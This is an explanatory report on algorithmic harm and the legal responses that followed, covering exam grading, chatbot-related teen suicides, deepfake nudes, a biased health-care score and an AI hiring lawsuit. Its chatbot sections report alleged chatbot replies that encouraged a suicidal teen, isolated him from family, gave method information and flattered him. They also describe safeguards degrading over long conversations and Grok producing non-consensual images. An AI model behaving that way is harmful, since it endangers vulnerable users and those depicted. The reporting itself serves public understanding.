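Students from earlier years were probably among those who lost out. A student whose work was better than that of 90% of candidates would have got an A in 2019, when 7.7% of grades were A-stars, but an A-star in 2020, when 13.9% of the grades teachers gave were A-stars. If two such students, one from each year, later applied for the same job or university course, the 2019 student would look weaker. Students who took their exams after grading returned to normal would be at the same disadvantage. Ofqual's report had warned that lenient grading in one year could disadvantage students in the years before and after it.

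The next year's applicants could also have lost out. If a popular course had to admit more students than planned in 2020 and asked some of them to wait a year, it would have had fewer places to offer in 2021.

Students with cautious teachers may have lost out to others in the 2020 cohort. A teacher who predicted how a student would do on an ordinary day might have given a B where a more generous teacher would have given the same student an A. The formula would have removed some of that difference. Students kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's, but this helped only a few of those with cautious teachers, because the formula had raised so few grades.

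These students are statistical victims. A student whose grade the formula had lowered could compare it with her teacher's grade and see how much she had lost, but an applicant whom a university rejected in 2021 could not know whether she would have got in if the 2020 grades had been lower. The student with a cautious teacher had received her teacher's grade, which was what the campaigners were demanding. Anyone campaigning for these students would also have had to argue that other teenagers should get lower grades.

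This does not mean the government should have kept the formula. A student who lost a university place because of her school's past results suffered a serious injustice, while grade inflation spread a smaller disadvantage over many people. A middle option was to allow free appeals on academic merit, which Foxglove had requested along with more weight on teachers' grades. Appeals could have corrected the worst errors with less inflation, though schools and exam boards would have struggled to decide so many before the university term began.

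### The International Baccalaureate in Norway

The International Baccalaureate (IB), whose diploma students take in more than 150 countries, also cancelled its 2020 exams. It calculated grades with a model that combined coursework, teachers' predictions and a "school context" factor based on the school's past results, but did not disclose how much weight each had. In July, thousands of students received lower grades than they had expected. The Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research (2020) asked the IB for an explanation after hearing from graduates and their parents.

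In August Norway's data protection authority gave notice that it intended to order the IB to correct the grades. It considered them unfair, inaccurate and not transparent enough, according to O'Hare and Amparbeng, in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*. The authority was applying the General Data Protection Regulation, an EU law that Norway also follows, which requires personal data, including grades, to be accurate. The authority thought a grade based partly on earlier students' results might not reflect the student's own ability.

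This objection was more fundamental than the complaints in England about consultation and appeals, and it would also apply to Ofqual's formula. It came from a general law that the EU had adopted before anyone thought of grading students this way. But any estimate of a student's result in an exam nobody sat has to draw on evidence about other people. A teacher predicting a grade, for example, also remembers how earlier students did.

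The authority's notice was not a final order. The IB adjusted its results that month and promised that no student's grade would fall. Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020) reported that the IB's lawyers denied it had broken the law and argued that the case belonged to the British regulator because the relevant office was in Cardiff. According to O'Hare and Amparbeng, the IB had also defended its model by saying that it had Ofqual's approval.

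### What changed in British law

The British measure most often linked to the exam affair is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies use to publish how and why they use an algorithm. The government promised to look into transparency measures in September 2020, a month after it withdrew the formula, and published the standard in November 2021. In its announcement, the government credited a review of bias in algorithms by its advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, though the timing would also fit a response to the exam affair. The review concentrated on policing, local government, financial services and recruitment, according to Lewis Silkin's *CDEI publishes final report on bias and algorithms*. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, uses the exam grades to explain why the standard was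 needed, but it appeared more than four years after the standard, so it is weak evidence of what led to it.

The review had recommended a mandatory duty, but the standard was voluntary at first. In February 2024 the government announced that central government would have to use it. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that public bodies had published 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them in the previous twelve months. Only six appeared during the voluntary period and the first months after the announcement. By April 2026 the total had reached 125. As with the Dutch register, the requirement is government policy, not an act of Parliament.

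A published record would have helped the 2020 students only if it had come early enough. Ofqual released its detailed account of the formula on results day. If it had released the same account in June, a teacher could have worked out what would happen to an exceptional student at a school with no recent top grades.

Parliament later loosened the legal limits on automated decisions. Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR had largely prohibited computers from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects without meaningful human involvement. It made exceptions for decisions that were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or explicitly agreed to by the person affected. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced this rule from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make such decisions by computer if they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest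 the decision and get a human to intervene. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

School grades are not sensitive data in this sense, so the stricter limits would not normally apply to a formula like Ofqual's. Students might not get the safeguards either. According to the newsletter Privacy Kit, Ofqual argued in 2020 that its grading was not automated decision-making because people were involved. In *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR*, the law scholar Cyndecka rejected that kind of argument in the IB's case, reasoning that a calculation can still be automated when teachers supply its inputs. Under the 2025 act, the test is whether there was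 meaningful human involvement "in the taking of the decision", and ministers can specify by regulation what counts.

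## Teenagers harmed by chatbots and fake nude images

Parliament passed no law after England's exam affair, but in the United States, the parents of two boys who died by suicide after months of talking to chatbots helped get two laws through California's legislature within a year of each other. The second law covers much more than what happened to the two boys. Two girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for a federal law, which Congress passed in 2025. It requires websites to remove a picture when the victim asks, but software can now produce such pictures far faster than victims can report them.

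### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI is an app where people chat with AI characters, many modelled on celebrities or fictional figures. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded it in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) describes the case in detail, but its facts are only allegations because Judge Anne Conway was ruling on requests to dismiss the lawsuit. According to those allegations, Setzer became addicted to the app within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the exchanges were sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. He withdrew from his family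 and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Just before his death, Setzer told the character that he could "come home" to her, and the reply urged him to do so. Neither message mentioned death, so a filter for words about suicide could have missed them.

On 21 May 2025 Conway let the main claims go ahead. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as defective products, and people who sued the makers of violent games have lost for that reason. But Garcia also complained about the app's design, saying that it did not check users' ages, that its characters imitated human habits such as stuttering, and that users could not shut out indecent content. Conway held that the app was a product for the purposes of those complaints. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected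 the characters' messages. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the messages were speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify.

The free-speech group FIRE objects in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge gave the question only a cursory analysis. No higher court answered it in this case, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia on confidential terms. The settlement also means no court will decide whether the app contributed to Setzer's death.

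### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using OpenAI's ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that he came to confide in the chatbot, and that its replies discouraged him from telling his family, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a note. His use allegedly grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

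The complaint blames specific decisions by OpenAI. It alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 the company instructed it to stay in such conversations. It also alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and only told the model to take extra care.

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing on 25 November 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reported that, according to the company, ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and he had, by his own account, had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions in order to get around the safeguards. The family's side accuses OpenAI of releasing the model he used, GPT-4o,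 despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

Some of the two parties' claims are compatible. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide just over 200 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. ChatGPT's total could include all of the crisis-line referrals that OpenAI cites in its defence, since those messages also mention suicide. A court would need to know what the other messages said, and what ChatGPT did after Adam ignored the referrals.

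### How long conversations weaken safeguards

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in a long exchange. OpenAI said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

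A chatbot bases each reply on its training, the developer's instructions, and as much of the conversation so far as the software can take in. After hundreds of messages, that conversation includes many of the chatbot's own replies, and it tends to continue in the same tone and with the same assumptions, for example that the user is only working on a story. If the developer trained and tested the safeguards mainly on short conversations, the chatbot has had little training in breaking off a long one.

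Longer conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards did not degrade. Suppose the safeguards work on 99% of the messages where they are needed, and that failures occur independently. Over 300 such messages, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A person in a crisis who talks to a chatbot all day is therefore likely to receive at least one bad reply, even from a system that looks very reliable in tests of single messages.

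In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it announced further changes, this time for cases where the risk emerges gradually.

### California's first chatbot law

State senator Steve Padilla's bill, California's SB 243, was under way before Adam Raine died. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) is an analysis of the bill for a hearing on 8 April 2025, three days before his death. Garcia's lawsuit had been public for more than five months by then. She held a press conference with Padilla and testified for the bill at several hearings, and StateScoop described the bill as "partly inspired" by her son's story. Padilla describes only one case, the death of "a teenager in Florida", in his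 statement for the final vote, which appears in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025).

The Raines sued on 26 August, after the bill had passed the Senate. On 27 August, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025) sent colleagues a letter that used both boys' stories to argue for the bill. The Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. Padilla drew openly on Setzer's case, which came first. Raine's case can only have helped the bill in its final stages.

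The law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. It requires operators to tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a published procedure for preventing messages that encourage suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. These duties protect adults too. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

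From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and the state will publish the figures. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law leaves out some of what Garcia complained about. It does not prohibit romantic or sexual role-play in text unless the chatbot directly tells a minor to engage in sexual conduct, and it does not require operators to find out how old their users are. Amendments in the Assembly narrowed the bill and removed independent audits, and the final text omits an earlier ban on using unpredictable rewards to keep people chatting. Garcia's testimony did not prevent these cuts. Character.AI went further than the law in November 2025 by stopping under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

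New York had already passed a law with similar disclosure and safety rules (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, 2025). The law took effect in November 2025 and protects users of any age.

### From a veto to "Adam's Law"

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a broader bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm or sexual exchanges, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. Newsom feared this would amount to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, because no developer can guarantee that a language model will never produce a harmful reply. Critics also said the bill would have required factually accurate answers,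 forcing companies and regulators to decide what was true, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

Newsom promised to develop a new bill in 2026. That January, OpenAI and the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, which had each proposed a California ballot measure, combined the two. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the year before. Lawmakers took up the subject again with SB 1119, which OpenAI supported. They named the bill "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine and passed it on 31 August 2026, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. Newsom signed it on 10 September (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

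The table compares the two laws, using the summary of SB 1119 in Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*.

| Problem alleged in the lawsuits | SB 243 (2025) | SB 1119 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A child talks about suicide | Crisis referral | Crisis referral, and notice to a parent if the threat is credible and imminent |
| Romantic role-play with a child | Mostly not covered | Operator liable if it does not take reasonable measures to prevent it |
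| Flattery, or replies that isolate a child from family | Not covered | The same liability |
| A child chats for hours with a system that remembers everything | A reminder every three hours | Time limits and restricted memory, which only a parent can change |
| The company does not know the user's age | Duties to minors do not apply | Operator must use an age signal |
| Nobody outside the company checks its safeguards | Yearly figures from July 2027 | Risk assessments before release and independent audits |

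Several of these duties correspond to allegations in the Raines' complaint, and the parents endorsed the bill. But lawmakers did not create all of them in response to Adam's death. Padilla's office says the liability rules build on AB 1064, which Bauer-Kahan had introduced before the Raines made their son's story public. The law named after Adam is based partly on earlier proposals that failed without his name attached. OpenAI's change of position probably also helped the bill pass, and the prospect of a public vote gave the company a reason to prefer a bill it could negotiate.

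The parents also went to Congress, where Garcia and Matthew Raine testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025. Garcia (2025) said the chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Six weeks later Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. When California passed its second law in August 2026, Padilla said the state was still filling a "regulatory void" that the federal government had left.

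### Two boys and a million users a week

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of all ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put the two groups, which overlap, at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

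OpenAI cautioned that when a condition is rare, even a good detector produces many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 out of a million users are planning suicide. A detector catches 800 of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, which is about 500 people. It flags 1,300 people in total, nearly four in ten of them by mistake, and misses 200 who are in danger.

Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. In US surveys, more than 1% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year, and people who are already desperate may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at any hour. OpenAI's 1.2 million will include people ChatGPT made worse, helped or did not affect, in unknown proportions. If it made the difference between life and death for one in 10,000 of them (an invented rate), that would be 120 people a week. Almost all of them would be statistical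 victims, because their families could not tell that the chatbot had mattered.

To estimate the effect, researchers would need a comparison, such as between the hospital records of users whom OpenAI happened to move to a safer model early and those of similar users whom it moved later. OpenAI measures its progress by the quality of replies. It estimated that its update had cut the rate of replies falling short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65%. Fewer people probably came to harm as a result, but the figure doesn't measure harm. The number of crisis referrals, which California will publish, is also hard to interpret, since a rise could mean more distress, better detection or more users.

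A lawsuit can provide details that the percentages leave out, such as how one boy's conversations with ChatGPT changed over seven months. But it cannot show what he would have done without the chatbot, and OpenAI's defence depends on that uncertainty. ChatGPT could still have made things worse even though he had earlier suicidal thoughts, and safeguards against suicide exist mainly for people who already have such thoughts.

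### Elliston Berry, Francesca Mani and the Take It Down Act

In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used an AI app to turn ordinary photographs of her and her friends into fake nudes and circulated them on Snapchat. Her mother tried for almost nine months to get them taken down, and Snapchat removed them after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Also in October 2023, Francesca Mani, 14, learned that boys at her high school in Westfield, New Jersey, had made fake nudes of her and other girls there. These cases didn't raise the dispute over cause that followed the two boys' deaths, because the pictures themselves were the injury.

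Both girls and their mothers began campaigning. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. In March 2025, both girls spoke at a meeting in the Capitol with Melania Trump. The House passed the bill 409 to 2, and President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without their consent, including realistic fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person pictured is a minor. Websites and apps that host users' content must remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim or someone acting for them, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal requirements, which took effect in May 2026.

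The removal duty addresses Berry's experience as directly as Detroit's lineup rules address the arrest of Robert Williams. She knew about the pictures and where they were, but the company ignored her family until a senator got involved. The idea of a federal law against sexual deepfakes was older, though, as a House bill that Mani supported dated from May 2023, five months before the boys at her school made their pictures.

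### Grok and 6,700 images an hour

Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, by asking Grok to undress them. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted the altered pictures publicly in reply. At the peak it produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, according to the research group AI Forensics. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and argues that rules for reporting single incidents tend to miss harm that builds up in this way.

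At that rate, Grok would have made more than 320,000 pictures in the 48 hours that the act gives a website to deal with the first one. If each request took two minutes to check, about 220 moderators working at any one time could keep up, which a large company can afford. Victims have a much harder task. A woman has to discover that the pictures exist, which many victims never will, then find each one and send a request. If forty strangers each ask for a new version of her photograph, they get forty different pictures, so the duty to remove identical copies does not help her.

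In January 2026, the act's removal duty was also still four months from taking effect. The act covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, but many of the Grok pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear. Its criminal offence was already in force, but it applies to publishing a picture, not making one, and it isn't obvious who the publisher is when a user requests a picture and a company's chatbot posts it.

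Public pressure on xAI worked faster than requests from victims could have. Within about two weeks, the company restricted Grok's image tools on X to paying customers, then said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. A change to the software can prevent thousands of pictures at once, including pictures of people who would never have found out about them. The Take It Down Act does not require makers of image tools to build in such limits. On 13 January the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes, but they too would have to find the picture and the person responsible.

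The act can still help someone in Berry's position, where a few pictures are on one service and the culprit is known. It would still be needed if toolmakers had a legal duty, because people can run image software on their own computers, beyond any company's control.

### Free speech, privacy and age checks

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed both SB 243 and the Take It Down Act. One objection to the Take It Down Act is that its 48-hour deadline gives websites little time to check a request, so they will delete lawful pictures to be safe. People could file false requests to suppress journalism or satire, and the act neither penalizes such requests nor gives the person who posted the picture a right of appeal. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself. Supporters can reply that a website can restore a picture it removed by mistake,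 but nobody can recall a fake nude that has spread through a school. This justifies removing a picture before checking the request, but it doesn't justify denying the poster an appeal afterwards, since allowing one would do victims little harm.

EFF argued that SB 243 regulates speech by its content because it requires a procedure for conversations about suicide. US courts allow such rules only if they are narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. EFF accepted that preventing suicide is probably such an interest, but considered the duty too vague. Lawmakers could reply with Conway's distinction between an app's design and the ideas expressed in it, although it comes from one trial court. SB 1119's rules against "excessive praise or flattery" depend on the content of messages, so they will probably be harder to defend than limits on hours of use or on memory, which are rules about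 design. When SB 243 passed, courts had already blocked two other California laws on children's use of online services.

Rules for children also require companies to know which users are children. Under SB 243, a company can avoid its extra duties by not finding out users' ages. SB 1119 relies on another California law, under which whoever sets up a device enters the user's age and apps receive only the age bracket. This reveals little about anyone, but a child can enter a false age or borrow an adult's phone. Checking identity documents would identify more children, but it would also require every adult to identify themselves before talking to a chatbot about their health or their marriage.

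Telling parents about a crisis involves a similar choice. Garcia said in her lawsuit that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and his therapist did not know he was using it. But some teenagers have reason to fear their parents, and others may stop confiding in anyone if they expect a chatbot to report them. SB 1119 requires notice only when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or the operator knows the child has already self-harmed. Companies will have to judge this with detectors like the one in the example above, which was wrong about nearly four in ten of the people it flagged.

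## A biased health-care score with no named victim

A widely used American health-care score put patients at a disadvantage without their knowledge, whereas the families who campaigned over chatbots and fake nudes knew what had happened to their children. None of the patients has become publicly known. Researchers found the problem in 2019 by comparing the records of almost 50,000 people.

### Why predicting costs disadvantaged Black patients

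Hospitals and insurers in the United States offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. The help is expensive, so they use software to choose who gets it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients given the same score by one such product. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most. It did not use race, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care.

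Suppose a year's care costs $2,500 per chronic condition for White patients and $2,000 for Black patients, and a programme takes every patient whose predicted cost is at least $10,000. White patients qualify with four conditions, but Black patients need five. If each group has 20 patients with four conditions and 10 with five, the programme takes 30 White patients and 10 Black patients. If it filled the same 40 places by number of conditions, it would take all 20 patients with five conditions and half of the 40 patients with four. If those with four were drawn equally from both groups, 20 of the 40 patients admitted would be Black.

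The software in this example predicts costs perfectly, so a developer who checked its predictions against later bills would find them accurate for both groups. The real score's predictions were also roughly accurate for both groups.

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015. They compared the scores with diagnoses, test results and bills. The hospital automatically considered anyone whose score was in the top 3% for its programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions.

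To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until no swap would bring in a sicker patient. In the simulation, this raised the Black share of patients flagged for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No real product would have achieved that, because the simulation used the number of conditions patients actually had, while software has to predict it. When the researchers trained new software to predict cost, 14.1% of its top group was Black. Switching to a better target, active chronic conditions, nearly doubled the share to 26.7%, still far below 46.5%. A count of conditions is also a rough measure of need, since it treats a mild illness like a severe one.

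### Why no patient could have found out

A Black patient excluded because of her score would have noticed, at most, that nobody offered her a nurse. If she had obtained her score, it would have looked like a reasonable forecast of her medical bills. She could have seen the unfairness only by comparing her score with the higher scores of White patients who were just as ill.

Even with the hospital's complete records, no one could have identified everyone who lost out. In the example, the programme took none of the 20 Black patients with four conditions. A fair process would have taken ten of them, but which ten would depend on how it broke ties, so the ten who lost out are statistical victims. It would also be hard to show that a particular patient's health had suffered, because extra help only makes a trip to the emergency room less likely.

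In the Netherlands, a nursery could see that the tax authority had stopped the benefits of many families of foreign origin. A doctor was less likely to notice a pattern in offers that patients never received. The researchers could find the pattern because they had the scores and the medical records, and knew what the software was designed to predict. Outsiders rarely have all this information about a commercial product.

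A patient who did find out might still have had no legal claim. Under US law, a neutral-looking practice has a *disparate impact* when it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under the main law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes.

### Letters, a new formula and a federal rule

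Newspapers identified the software as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. On 25 October 2019, the date of the *Science* issue that carried the study, New York's health and financial services departments sent UnitedHealth a letter telling it to stop using the software unless the company could show that it did not discriminate. Optum replied that hospitals were supposed to combine the cost prediction with other information, including doctors' judgement. That December, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked two federal agencies and five insurers what they were doing about biased algorithms. In 2022 California's attorney general asked 30 hospital chief executives similar questions.

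Before publication, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They tested it on old records, so the result does not show how many hospitals later switched to a better score.

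In 2024 the federal health department, HHS, issued a rule against discrimination in health care. It covers "patient care decision support tools", which include simple checklists as well as AI. Hospitals and insurers that receive federal money must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination from these tools, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. The study was only one influence on the rule, as doctors and researchers had also been criticising medical formulas that adjusted a patient's results by race, such as those for kidney function.

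The duty to look for problems fits those formulas better than it fits the 2019 score. It applies to tools that use variables measuring race, sex, age or certain other characteristics. Impact Pro had no race variable, but its score did use age and sex, so the duty would have covered it. However, the rule does not require hospitals to check whether cost is a fair measure of illness.

The provision on decision tools has survived so far. After a federal court struck down the parts of the rule on gender identity, the government published a list of the cancelled provisions in the Federal Register (2026), which did not include the one on decision tools. HHS (2026) said in June that the rule's core protections remained in effect. It is less certain how firmly HHS will enforce them, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact a low priority.

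New York sent its letter as quickly as any official responded to a named victim, but what followed was slower and weaker. Hospitals had to start looking for biased tools in May 2025, five and a half years after the study. By comparison, websites had to start removing fake nudes two years and seven months after a classmate made them of Elliston Berry. Robert Williams waited four years after his story became public, but he got compensation and rules that a court can enforce. No patient is known to have received money because of the score or a letter explaining it.

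However, the response was broader than most that began with harm to one person. The developer tested its score on millions of patients, and the federal rule applies to every kind of decision tool, while Williams's settlement binds one police department.

### When employers share a screening tool

Job applicants also seldom learn how others fared, and if many employers buy the same software, the same applicant may be wrongly rejected by all of them. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects half of qualified applicants, and a qualified applicant applies to ten employers. If every employer used a different tool with this error rate and the errors were unrelated, the chance of ten rejections would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If all ten used the same tool and it judged the applicant the same way each time, the chance would be one in two. Each employer would reject half of its qualified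 applicants in both cases, so none could detect the difference from its own figures.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that this pattern matters morally even when the errors are random. Employers often turn people down for poor reasons, but an applicant can try elsewhere unless a shared tool rejects them everywhere.

Real tools are unlikely to be this uniform. Workday's software, which employers use to manage job applications, has a feature called Candidate Skills Match. It compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and gives the match a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", so the same person can rate poorly for one job and well for another. Employers can also switch the feature off or ignore the result.

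### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). He sued Workday in February 2023. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers decide whom to reject.

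A hundred rejections don't prove discrimination. In 2024 employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If someone had a 3% chance of an offer each time (an invented figure), they would be rejected a hundred times in a row about one time in twenty by luck alone.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but she let Mobley argue disparate impact, which employment law allows individuals to do. In July 2024 she ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains how Lin distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet's maker is not responsible if an employer uses it to remove everyone over 40, but Workday's software, according to the lawsuit,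 helped decide who went forward.

In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the relevant period, and that hundreds of millions of people might be invited to sue. Lin answered in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

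Her reasoning on standing avoids having to work out who would have been chosen. The injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants who want a court to stop the practice need not show that they would have got a job. They may have to show more to win damages. By the same logic, all 20 Black patients with four conditions in the example would have suffered an injury, not just an unknown ten.

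The EEOC, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, supported Mobley early in the case. In April 2025, Trump ordered the agency to stop relying on disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private lawsuits can continue, so people willing to sue in their own names have become more important. Workday has argued that the age discrimination law does not let job applicants claim disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts agree. Judge Lin allowed the claims and refused in July 2026 to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

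Mobley got the case into court as a named plaintiff, but to win he needs a statistical comparison, and his side has struggled to get the data. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its own bias tests secret because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over applicants' records, because the records belonged to the employers. Some of the employers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for them, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. In July the court rejected an argument that Workday possessed the records because they were on its servers. By contrast, Obermeyer and his colleagues could link every score to a medical record.

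More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them also sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age group, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contain no ages.

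Workday also notes that the plaintiffs report rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason not to infer bias from rejections alone, but applicants could be rejected by both groups of employers and still fare worse with one of them. A better test would compare how often similarly qualified older and younger applicants advanced with and without the features. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, so Mobley, a named plaintiff, has not been established as a victim.

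Lawmakers can require such comparisons without waiting for a plaintiff. In 2021, before Mobley sued, New York City passed a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a summary of a yearly bias audit. The audits compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity. They don't have to cover age or disability, so they would not test two of Mobley's main claims.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

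In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) classifies the harms of AI by whose interests they damage. *Individual harm* falls on an identifiable person. *Collective harm* is the total of such harms across a group. *Societal harm* is damage to an interest of society at large that, in her view, goes beyond the sum of individual interests. If police use a racially biased face recognition system, they may harm one person of colour, and collectively all the people of colour they scan. Smuha adds that everyone, scanned or not and whatever their colour, has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally.

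She gives several reasons why lawsuits by individuals deal poorly with societal harm. People may not know that a system has harmed them, which she calls the *knowledge gap problem*. The patients in the 2019 study had this problem. A person's own loss may also be too small to justify the cost of a challenge, which she calls the *threshold problem*. And people can consent to a practice that harms others, for example by sharing data that a company then uses to target someone else.

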